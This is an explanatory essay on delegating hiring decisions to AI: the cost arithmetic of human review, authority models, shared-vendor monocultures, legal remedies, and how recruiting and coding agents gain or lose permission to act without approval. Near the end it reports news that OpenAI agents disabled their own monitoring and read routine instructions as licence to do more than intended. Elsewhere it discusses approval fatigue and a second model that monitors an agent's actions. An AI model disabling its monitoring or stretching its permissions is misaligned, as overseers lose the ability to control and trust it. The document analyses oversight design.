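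It also matters whether a person chose to delegate. Many of the American recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had little choice about using AI. One said her company had set a corporate goal of using AI to be more productive the following year, and that a leader had told each of them to look for ways to use it more. Others feared that companies without AI would fail, or adopted it because applicants were using it to send more applications, many of them irrelevant. Yet the recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Someone who delegates because her manager insists, and saves little time by doing so, has probably lost agency overall.

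Delegation can also help people act on their own standards. One interviewee didn't want to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did very well in a take-home test. If she believed the acquaintance shouldn't count, the tool helped her act on that belief. However, she concluded that ChatGPT was "not biased", which a single good result can't show.

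Many people want to keep an approval step. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classifies 1,535 responses from software developers by the most autonomy they would accept from AI in a given task. The median answer was that AI could produce the work, but that it should take effect only after the developer explicitly approved it. For design and for work with people, the median was one level lower, with AI giving advice and the developer doing the work. The developers had doubts about AI's judgement and empathy, and about accountability. Recruiters might well set a similar limit, since they also work with people. But the answers don't show how carefully developers read the work they approve.

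Delegating hiring decisions to an AI system can give some people more control and others less. Twenty recruiters at a large company might each have their own idea of a good candidate. If the company makes them all use one model with one cut-off, its managers gain control over hiring that they didn't have before, and the recruiters lose most of theirs.

The vendor also gains influence. Chan and colleagues warn that people can lose power gradually, as separate groups each find it worthwhile to delegate a little more and none sees a large enough risk to stop. If hundreds of employers let the same vendor's model choose whom to interview, an update to that model could change who gets interviews at all of them, without any employer deciding to change its standards.

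## When does it pay to drop the sign-off, and who bears the cost?

An employer that looks only at its own costs should keep the sign-off if the recruiter's good overrides are worth more than the combined cost of her bad overrides and her time. Even if her overrides make the decisions more accurate, they may not be worth paying for, because reading applications takes hours.

### The employer's rule

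Let p be the chance that the tool was wrong to reject a particular applicant. As in the earlier override arithmetic, F is the share of wrong outputs the recruiter corrects and S is the share of correct outputs she spoils. If a good override is worth V to the employer, a bad one wastes W, and reading the file costs C, then reviewing the rejection pays when:

pFV − (1 − p)SW > C

Reading all 950 rejections from the earlier example would cost about $2,610, at three minutes per file and $55 an hour, Aka and colleagues' figure for the full cost of a recruiter's time. The example also assumes that interviewing someone the tool wrongly rejected is worth $400 to the employer, that interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes $100, and that the recruiter reverses 1% of the correct rejections. Apart from the hourly cost, these figures are invented.

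| Wrong rejections | Share she corrects | Value of good overrides | Cost of bad overrides | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | $4,800 | $910 | $2,610 | +$1,280 |
| 20 | 30% | $2,400 | $930 | $2,610 | −$1,140 |
| 10 | 30% | $1,200 | $940 | $2,610 | −$2,350 |
| 40 | 15% | $2,400 | $910 | $2,610 | −$1,120 |

If she corrects 30% of the errors, the review pays for itself once the tool has wrongly rejected about 30 people. Halving either the tool's errors or the share she corrects turns the profit in the first row into a similar loss. The value of a good candidate matters just as much. If it were $800, as it might be for a hard-to-fill job, the review would pay for itself even with 20 wrong rejections.

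Now suppose she glances at each file for six seconds, catches 2% of the wrong rejections and reverses 0.1% of the right ones. The glances cost $87 in total. With 20 wrong rejections, the employer loses about $20 on the glances, compared with $1,140 on a proper review. An employer that wants a sign-off only to satisfy its lawyers or to mention on its careers page will therefore prefer the glance.

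### Formal and real authority

In the table, the recruiter's attention is fixed, but in practice it depends partly on how much she has to do and whether her work affects the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how this works between people. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

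In their model, a boss employs a subordinate to look for a project. The main assumptions are:

- The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random.
- The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match.
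- The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder, at a rising cost.
- They can't agree on a project in advance, only on who will have the right to choose one.

Suppose the boss keeps that right. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect:

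EB + (1 − E)eαB

In hiring, the recruiter is the boss and the tool is the subordinate. Suppose the tool makes a proposal 80% of the time and the recruiter works out her own answer 10% of the time. The tool's proposal then decides 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8), even though she has the right to overrule it every time. If she had time to work out her own answer in half of all cases, this would fall to 40%.

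In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss rubber-stamps a proposal when she has no better information, because approving it is then her best choice. They show that she investigates less when she supervises more people or when the decision is more urgent. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves an urgent proposal without checking it. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and one day to review them has both a heavy load and an urgent deadline.

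In their model, though, some overload is good for the organisation. The subordinate gains more from investigating when he expects to get his way, so he works harder if the boss is too busy to interfere. Being overruled doesn't make software put in less effort. An employer that overloads its recruiters therefore loses control over decisions without getting this benefit, unless the vendor responds by improving the tool.

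The boss's willingness to approve also depends on the assumption that the subordinate's favourite proposal won't harm her. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals would harm her, even an uninformed boss can use her veto to get information. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides checkable evidence that rules out the harmful ones. A recruiter could similarly refuse to confirm a batch of rejections until the software lists the requirement each applicant failed to meet.

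### When a better AI leads to worse decisions

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an employer with both a recruiter and an AI system. The AI finds the employer's favourite option with probability E and needs no motivation. The recruiter finds her own favourite with probability e, which rises with her effort. Her favourite is worth b to her, and the AI's choice is worth βb to her, where β is between 0 and 1.

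The employer first chooses who will make the final decision. The recruiter then chooses how hard to work. After that, the party not chosen to decide reports what they have found to the one who was, who then makes the decision.

If the recruiter makes the final decision, she uses her own answer whenever she has one and otherwise accepts the AI's. Having her own answer is therefore worth (1 − Eβ)b more to her than having none. If the AI makes the final decision, her answer is used only when the AI has none, so it is worth (1 − E)b. The second amount is never larger than the first, so she works at least as hard when she makes the final decision. In both cases she works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

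The employer must therefore choose between an AI that picks what the employer wants and a recruiter who works harder when she is in charge. The table shows an example with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2. The employer's result is 1 if it always gets its favourite option.

| How often the AI finds an answer | How often the recruiter does, if she decides | Employer's result | How often the recruiter does, if the AI decides | Employer's result |
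|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 85% | 0.81 | 70% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.86 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 53% | 0.92 | 5% | 0.95 |

If an AI finds an answer 60% of the time, the employer should let the recruiter make the final decision, though using no AI would be better still. If the AI finds an answer 95% of the time, the employer should let it decide. Between those rates, a better AI helps, but it has to be very good to make up for the effort the recruiter no longer makes.

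Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best one available, but only if the recruiter's interests are fairly close to the employer's and her effort falls sharply as the AI improves. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the recruiter dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid using them.

The paper has no data, but Dell'Acqua's experiment supports part of the argument, since recruiters spent longer on each application when they had a weaker tool. The model also omits time savings, the main reason many employers buy these tools. It counts the recruiter's reduced effort as a loss to the employer, but the employer could use the hours she saves to fill other jobs. A deliberately worse tool would also misjudge more applicants. An employer could get some of the same benefit by withholding a good tool's output for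 a random share of applications, so that the recruiter decides those herself.

### What AI has saved so far

The most detailed recent figures come from the live hiring experiment by Aka and colleagues. They estimate that the AI interviews cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, saving roughly $4,300. They calculated this without timing the recruiters, by assuming that recruiters review applications in batches of 200 until they have filled 35 interview places, and that they need fewer batches when more candidates pass.

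About 6,400 applicants each spent some 40 minutes on the AI interview, or 4,170 hours altogether, which is about 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved. Counting time alone, the exchange is worthwhile only if an applicant's hour is worth about a dollar or less. Better matches between people and jobs could make it worthwhile even if applicants' time is worth more, but the experiment didn't follow anyone's performance at work.

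AI can also add to recruiters' work. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent experiment took about twice as long to review interviews led by the AI as those led by people. That employer gained mainly from better hiring. The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues had marginal gains in efficiency and reported no great improvement in the quality of the people they placed.

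People still reviewed the candidates in all of these studies, so none of them measured the saving from dropping a sign-off. The $4,300 is therefore not an estimate of what it costs an employer to keep its reviewers.

### What the applicant loses

The employer's rule doesn't count what applicants lose. Suppose an interview gives a wrongly rejected applicant a one-in-twenty chance of a job worth $20,000 more to them than their next best option. Losing the interview then costs them $1,000 on average. In the row of the first table with 20 wrong rejections and a 30% correction rate, a proper review would recover six interviews, worth $6,000 in total to the applicants. The employer would still drop the review, because keeping it would lose the employer $1,140 and the $6,000 would all go to the applicants.

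Society wouldn't gain the whole $6,000, though, because if one of the six gets the post, somebody else doesn't. Society gains only if the job goes to a person who will do it better or needs it more. A single wrong rejection may therefore cost society much less than it costs the applicant. The loss is more serious when the same people are wrongly rejected repeatedly.

### One tool, many employers

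This could happen if many employers use one vendor. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that when organisations' systems share components, more people will be rejected everywhere they apply.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* tested this with data on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got a "do not recommend" every time. If the four results were independent, roughly 3% would be rejected every time at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people, whereas nearly 36,000 applied for four.

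One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly once could hurt their chances at several employers.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applying to a plausible range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

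It is less clear how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. The researchers had no measure of the applicants' quality, and employers that don't share a vendor would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers compared their results with an earlier study, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. But Kline and colleagues had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the companies had few weak candidates to agree about.

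Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the employers share a tool, although a shared tool changes which ten. Even with a shared tool, rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by all of them, because the first employer's runner-up can be the second employer's top choice.

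This is right about the total, but it also matters who is left out. If the 90 jobs reopened every year and the shared tool never changed, the same ten people could be out of work each time. With separate tools, different people would be more likely to miss out each year. Ten people each missing one year of work is probably better than one person missing ten, since long unemployment uses up savings and makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan note that firms often experiment with their algorithms, which would reduce the problem, but the stored game results show that a score can last a long time.

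Sharing a tool can also lower the quality of hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who hire one person each, in random order. Each can use its own ranking, with errors independent of the other employer's, or a more accurate ranking from a vendor. Hedden and Raghavan explain that both employers may prefer the vendor's ranking whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both used their own. Two independent rankings together contain more information than one shared ranking, but neither employer has a reason to use its own.

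The effect in that model is modest and appears only under certain conditions. Real employers' mistakes also aren't independent, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms often learn from similar data. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that separate tools chose somewhat better people than an ordinary shared tool. A shared tool that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but they doubt it would be practical to build.

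Human reviewers are one source of independent opinions. Suppose the same tool wrongly rejects someone at ten employers. If each employer's recruiter independently has a 30% chance of catching the mistake, the chance that all ten miss it is about 3%. If each has a 2% chance of catching it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 82%. Review can therefore protect people from being rejected everywhere even when it isn't worth the cost to any one employer.

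An employer can sometimes profit from giving this second opinion. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if all its competitors rely on one tool, the employer can find good people they have overlooked. For example, a former army logistics officer rejected by every other warehouse is still available. But the employer will find her only if somebody reads the rejected applications.

### Pressures on the employer

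High application volume gives employers a reason to drop human sign-off. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, which would take 120 hours to read at three minutes each. An employer that stops reading them cuts its costs immediately, while most of the harm from its mistakes falls on applicants. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

As long as rejected applicants can't see how the tool scored them, the threat of a lawsuit gives employers only a weak reason to keep human review. Applicants' trust may matter more, because an employer loses money if good people don't apply. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on recorded interviews that AI assesses. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring such an interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and put off women and the best-qualified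 applicants most.

That doesn't show that applicants want a human sign-off, since they may just dislike talking to a camera. eWeek reports that in the voice agent experiment, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI over a human interviewer. Applicants also can't tell from outside whether a recruiter reads their files or just clicks "confirm", so an employer that pays for careful review gets little credit for it.

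### Four remedies

Governments can change these incentives by requiring review, making employers pay for errors, requiring audits, or giving applicants a right of appeal.

| Remedy | What the employer pays for | How it could comply without helping applicants | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review | The reviewer's time | Have her glance at every file | Those she doesn't notice |
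| Liability | Harm that somebody proves | Keep few records and settle quietly | Those nobody discovers or the law doesn't cover |
| Audits | Testing the tool | Combine results so that bad ones disappear | Rare or individual mistakes |
| Right of appeal | Reviewing those who object | Make appeals slow or hard to find | Those affecting people who don't appeal |

Mandatory review has the weakest effect on incentives. It can make the employer pay a reviewer to open the files, but it doesn't make her good overrides more valuable to the employer. In the example, the cheapest way to comply is still to pay her $87 to glance at the files.

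Liability makes the employer pay for wrong rejections. With 20 wrong rejections, a proper review corrects six and leaves the employer $1,140 worse off, so the employer would do it if each uncorrected error cost it at least $190 on average. If only one in 100 wrongly rejected applicants won a claim, the average award would have to be $19,000. An employer facing these costs could also choose something cheaper than review, such as a better tool. But discrimination law covers only some errors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that people rejected everywhere may share no trait the law protects, such as race or age.

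Liability rules also affect an employer's incentive to check AI decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that parent companies and directors should be more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. This principle would be fair to an overloaded recruiter, who would be less liable because she has too many files to review. Applying it to her employer would be a mistake, because the employer could then reduce its liability by giving her more files. Colorado's new act restricts contracts that shift liability for discrimination to another company. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that this conflicts with standard contracts between sophisticated businesses. But an employer would have less reason to check a tool if the vendor could promise to cover all of the employer's losses.

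Audits are the best remedy for shared errors, since no single employer can see that an applicant has failed everywhere else. But audits have to examine each job separately, because pooled results can hide failures. Across all the pymetrics positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants', which easily passes the American four-fifths test. Individually, 10.6% of the positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the real figures could differ. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that agencies seek data from vendors and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

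A right of appeal uses the applicant's own knowledge, which the tool may lack. Suppose 25% of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants appeal, but only 5% of the 930 rightly rejected. The recruiter then has about 52 files to read, and nearly one in ten is a wrongful rejection, compared with one in 50 among all the rejections. If she is as accurate as before, reading the appeals earns the employer about $410, while reading every rejection would lose it $1,140.

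This works only while people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people without one. Applicants already use AI to send more applications, and they could easily use it to appeal every rejection. The recruiter would then be back to reading 950 files. CCIA warned about this kind of overload in Colorado, saying that notices about routine decisions such as shift changes could turn the right to human review into a "procedural formality". It counted hiring rejections among the high-impact decisions that deserve attention, but rejections alone could cause the same problem at a large employer.

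In the example, auditing 50 random rejections and reading the 52 appeals would cost about $280, roughly a tenth of the cost of reading all 950. The employer would also learn more about the tool per dollar. But the appeals would correct only one or two of the 20 wrong rejections, whereas a proper review would correct six. The other wrongly rejected applicants would benefit only if the audit led to a better tool before they next applied.

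## How is authority to act without approval granted and withdrawn?

An employer can let an AI system reject applicants without approval and still require approval for offers. Choosing which actions need approval matters more with AI agents than with scoring tools, because one agent may write to candidates, book interviews, reject applicants and draft offer letters. The employer has to decide which of these the agent may do alone, and when to withdraw that permission.

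### How agents ask for permission

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent prepares each action and waits for a person to approve it. LinkedIn's Hiring Pro, for instance, drafts messages to possible candidates, and the hiring manager reviews and edits each one before sending it. Social Media Today reports that managers can send up to five of these messages per job.

Standing permission covers a class of actions in advance. Oracle's *Inbox Response Agent to Answer Candidate Emails* describes an agent that answers candidates' questions from the employer's policy documents. The agent replies only to a candidate's first email, and only if the email contains five questions or fewer and the documents answer all of them. Everything else goes to the recruiter, including questions about salary comparisons or discrimination.

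Other employers set a limit on volume or spending. Pin's agent shortlists or contacts up to 10 new candidates a day by default, and the employer can raise this to 100, according to the company's *AI Agent (Auto Shortlist and Auto Outreach)*. The agent from Workable, another recruiting software company, uses one prepaid credit for each applicant it screens, so the credits work as a budget. But applicants who fail a fixed knockout question use no credits, so the budget doesn't limit how many of them the software rejects.

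Under full automatic approval, the agent doesn't wait for anyone, though some checks may remain. There can be several levels of approval before that, as in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation, in manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the user's working folder without asking. In plan mode, it proposes a plan and normally waits for approval before changing anything. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, and a last mode skips nearly all checks. Users can also block particular actions, and these blocks apply in every mode.

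An employer should also ask whose permissions the agent is using. Workday (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts with its own permissions from one that acts with those of the worker it represents. The second kind is convenient, but an agent that represents a recruiter may be free to reject applicants if she is.

### How a recruiting agent gains authority

To set up Workable's agent, a recruiter first describes the job. The agent drafts an advert and a profile of the ideal candidate, then scores each applicant out of 100 against that profile. The employer can separately switch five powers on or off: sourcing, outreach, screening, automatic advancement and automatic disqualification. These settings can apply to the whole account, one job or a single candidate.

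Automatic disqualification is off by default. Workable advises leaving it off for the first run, so that the recruiter can review the agent's judgements before letting it act on them. This is sensible, but the first run tests the agent's rejections only if she opens the files of people it would have rejected. If she looks only at its top candidates, she will turn on automatic disqualification without having checked whether the agent rejects good applicants.

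Pin's agent starts with a calibration step in which the recruiter approves or declines about five candidates. Pin then recommends starting with a shortlist that the recruiter can check and adding outreach later. Five candidates are too few to measure the agent's accuracy, because an agent that misjudged one candidate in five would still get all five right about a third of the time.

MangoApps' *Recruiting Agent App Overview* sets out the powers of another agent in more detail.

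| Act | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Score applicants | Act alone, if the employer turns this on |
| Acknowledge an application | Act alone, if the employer turns this on and the agent's confidence is at least 95% |
| Invite someone to a phone screen | Act only after approval |
| Schedule an interview | Act only after approval, unless the employer changes this |
| Reject an applicant | Act only after approval |
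| Make an offer | Draft the letter for approval, unless the employer changes this |

MangoApps also limits the agent to 50 autonomous actions a day by default. If rejection emails counted towards this limit, sending 950 of them would take 19 days, which would give the employer time to notice a serious fault.

The approval step is less strict than it appears in the table, because managers can approve many requests at once. The agent gains more autonomy through "successful actions", so if an approved action counts as a success, a manager who approves everything in bulk will increase the autonomy of an agent whose actions nobody has checked.

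The documentation is also inconsistent about rejections. It describes them as always needing approval, but lists a setting that automatically sends rejection emails to candidates who score below 40. This setting may only create a request that a person still has to approve. Elsewhere in the same guide, a score between 30 and 39 leads to human review. An employer could find out what happens by running a few invented applicants through the product's test mode.

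Other vendors say their agents leave the decision to people. A LinkedIn engineering head told Computer Weekly that the company's Hiring Assistant doesn't make autonomous choices, and Workday describes its recruiting agent as "leaving the hiring decision to recruiters". But Workday's *Steps*, a page from its administrator guide, explains how an employer can use fixed rules to decline candidates automatically at any stage. An employer could therefore reject an applicant automatically even if its AI agent has no power to reject anyone.

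### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed data on how people use these settings come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions.

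Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

Anthropic infers that new users check each of an agent's actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, and that as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that a legal requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

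Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. To see whether people would stop a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

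The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose by approving because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference could come from the kind of work they were doing.

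### Inattention or better supervision?

There is evidence for both. Many people plainly stop reading individual prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But the many rejected plans suggest that they pay more attention when the agent asks about the direction of the work than when it asks about one of a hundred small steps. (Plans are also more a matter of taste, so users may reject a plan that isn't harmful.)

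The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of good supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%. These figures don't show how many mistakes users missed. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may have been attempting harder tasks.

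Moving from approving each step to monitoring the whole task makes sense if the person monitoring can spot and correct failures. Programmers often can, because they can run the code and compare it with the previous version before release. Most of these data come from software work, not hiring, and Anthropic warns that the change may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

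Hiring is a harder case because an agent's actions may be more difficult to undo and its mistakes more difficult to notice. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled across its customers were irreversible, but it gave sending an email to a customer as an example, and much of what a recruiting agent does to an applicant ends in an email. The employer also rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a recruiter could watch a dashboard, ready to intervene, and see nothing wrong with 950 rejections.

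Agents can also stop themselves to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification. An employer that switches a recruiting agent to full automatic approval should check whether it will still ask when an instruction is unclear.

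### When to grant authority

The employer's savings are a poor basis for deciding which approvals to drop, because they don't include the harm to applicants. Four other considerations are more useful.

One is reversibility, meaning whether the employer can undo a mistake before it does harm. Recruitly, another vendor, promises that a recruiter can reverse anything its AI does. This is a good rule for database changes, but restoring an applicant's record doesn't unsend a rejection email or reopen a post that someone else has filled.

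The risk to applicants matters because they have no say in the delegation. A recruiter who turns off the approval prompts puts their chances of a job at risk, whereas a programmer who does so is often risking his own work.

The employer also needs a measured error rate for the specific act the agent would perform without approval. Scheduling a thousand interviews correctly is not evidence that the agent rejects the right people.

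Finally, the employer must be able to detect failures, because a fault continues until someone finds and fixes it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions over a five-day week. If it gets 5% wrong but the employer finds and fixes the problem after a day, it makes 10 mistakes. If it gets only 1% wrong but nobody finds out for a year, it makes 520.

The table applies these criteria to four acts.

| Act | Can the employer undo it? | Stakes for the candidate | Can it measure errors? | Will it notice a mistake? | Suggested authority |
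|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an interview | Usually | Low | Easily | Usually, within days | Act alone |
| Sending a message | Only by sending a correction | Depends on the content | For factual answers | Sometimes | Act alone for listed types of message, with a daily limit |
| Rejecting an applicant | Rarely in time | High | With great difficulty | Rarely | Propose, and wait for a person who reads the file |
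| Making an offer | At a high cost | High | For the terms of the offer | Often, but perhaps too late | Draft, and wait for approval |

Scheduling is the easiest task to delegate because the candidate or the interviewer will usually complain about a bad time. The software company ServiceNow has an agent that stops for the recruiter to confirm the context, choose the slot and review the invitation. Sharma explains that human judgement adds value at these checkpoints. An employer could probably drop the invitation review after a few weeks without errors. But the agent should still pass any request for a disability adjustment to a person. It also shouldn't cancel an interview because a candidate was slow to reply, since that amounts to a rejection.

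Messages to candidates vary too much for a single rule on approval. An acknowledgement can hardly go wrong, but if an agent wrongly tells a candidate that the company doesn't sponsor visas, she may withdraw without the employer ever learning why. Oracle's restrictions are a good model because they confine the agent to questions that the employer's documents answer. The employer should still read a sample of the replies, since the documents may be out of date.

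Contacting possible candidates for the first time is less risky. Tezi's *Why Auto-Approve?* describes a setting that approves every prospect on the agent's list, at a weekly rate the recruiter chooses. The recruiter can still remove names before the emails go out. Tezi argues that checking prospects by hand takes a lot of time for little benefit. That is plausible for the people who get an email, because an unwanted one does them little harm, but less convincing for people the search leaves out, who may never hear about the job.

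Rejection does badly on all four criteria, but it produces the most work, so it is the task an employer most wants to delegate. An employer that can't afford to have someone read every file could let the agent propose rejections, then hold the emails until the employer has checked a random sample and finished the first interviews. Rejections would stay reversible for longer, but applicants would have to wait. Rejections based on fixed rules about facts, such as a required licence, are a reasonable exception if appeals are quick.

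One reason to keep human approval for offers is that a candidate may resign from another job because of one, so a wrong salary or start date can do real damage before anyone corrects it. Checking is also cheap, because one post usually needs only one or two offers. Ten minutes of a recruiter's time costs about $9 at the $55 an hour used earlier, compared with $2,610 for reading 950 rejected applications.

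### The scope of a delegation

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than was intended. Employers should therefore state what each delegation covers instead of expecting the agent to infer it from the task.

The earlier instruction to fill a warehouse manager's post by the end of March states a goal but hardly any limits. A better instruction would let the agent offer interview times to people on an approved list, reschedule each interview once, and answer questions using two named documents. It would forbid the agent to reject anyone, change the job requirements or discuss pay. Anything else would need approval, and the permission would end when the vacancy closed. Where possible, the software should block actions outside these limits, because an agent can misread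 a written instruction.

A permission can also be broader than it looks. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything. Auto mode now ignores such rules. Similarly, an employer that gave a hiring agent permission to "update candidate records" would also be letting it reject people if "declined" is one of the fields in the record.

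### When to withdraw authority

The employer should decide what will end a permission before granting it, while nobody yet depends on the time it saves. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Workable's agent has a narrower rule. It stops handling a candidate as soon as a person interacts with them, which doesn't protect applicants whose files nobody opens.

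One reason to withdraw authority is drift, a gradual change in what the agent does or in the applicants it assesses. Suppose an agent normally proposes rejecting 80 of 100 weekly applicants, and one week it proposes rejecting 92. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump. The cause might be a weaker group of applicants or a fault in the agent, so the employer should pause automatic action and read some of the files before deciding which it is. The employer should also compare the rates for different groups, since these can change while the overall rate stays steady.

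Even a few complaints deserve serious weight, since most applicants can't tell that anything went wrong. If two people say the agent ignored a foreign qualification, dozens more may have been affected and said nothing. The employer can search its records for similar cases and suspend that kind of rejection until it knows what happened.

Permission to act without approval should end automatically when the model changes, because the employer has measured only the old model's errors. An update that improves average accuracy may still misjudge people the old version assessed correctly. Claude Code allows auto mode only with models on an approved list and otherwise starts in manual mode. An employer could ask its vendor for the same arrangement, or at least for notice of each update, and then test the new version on old applications before letting it act without approval.

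Someone must also be able to stop the agent. In Workable, a person can start or stop it for a job only if they have permission both to edit the job and to manage the agent's actions. A recruiter who can only edit the job must ask a colleague. It makes sense to restrict who can start an agent, but a recruiter who sees it sending wrong rejections on a Friday evening should be able to stop it herself.

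The recruiter will then have to do the agent's work. If the employer has cut its recruiting team because the agent saved time, there may be nobody to read the next 950 files, and the recruiter will be tempted to approve them in bulk. The employer therefore needs a plan for the backlog, such as extending the deadline or bringing in extra reviewers.
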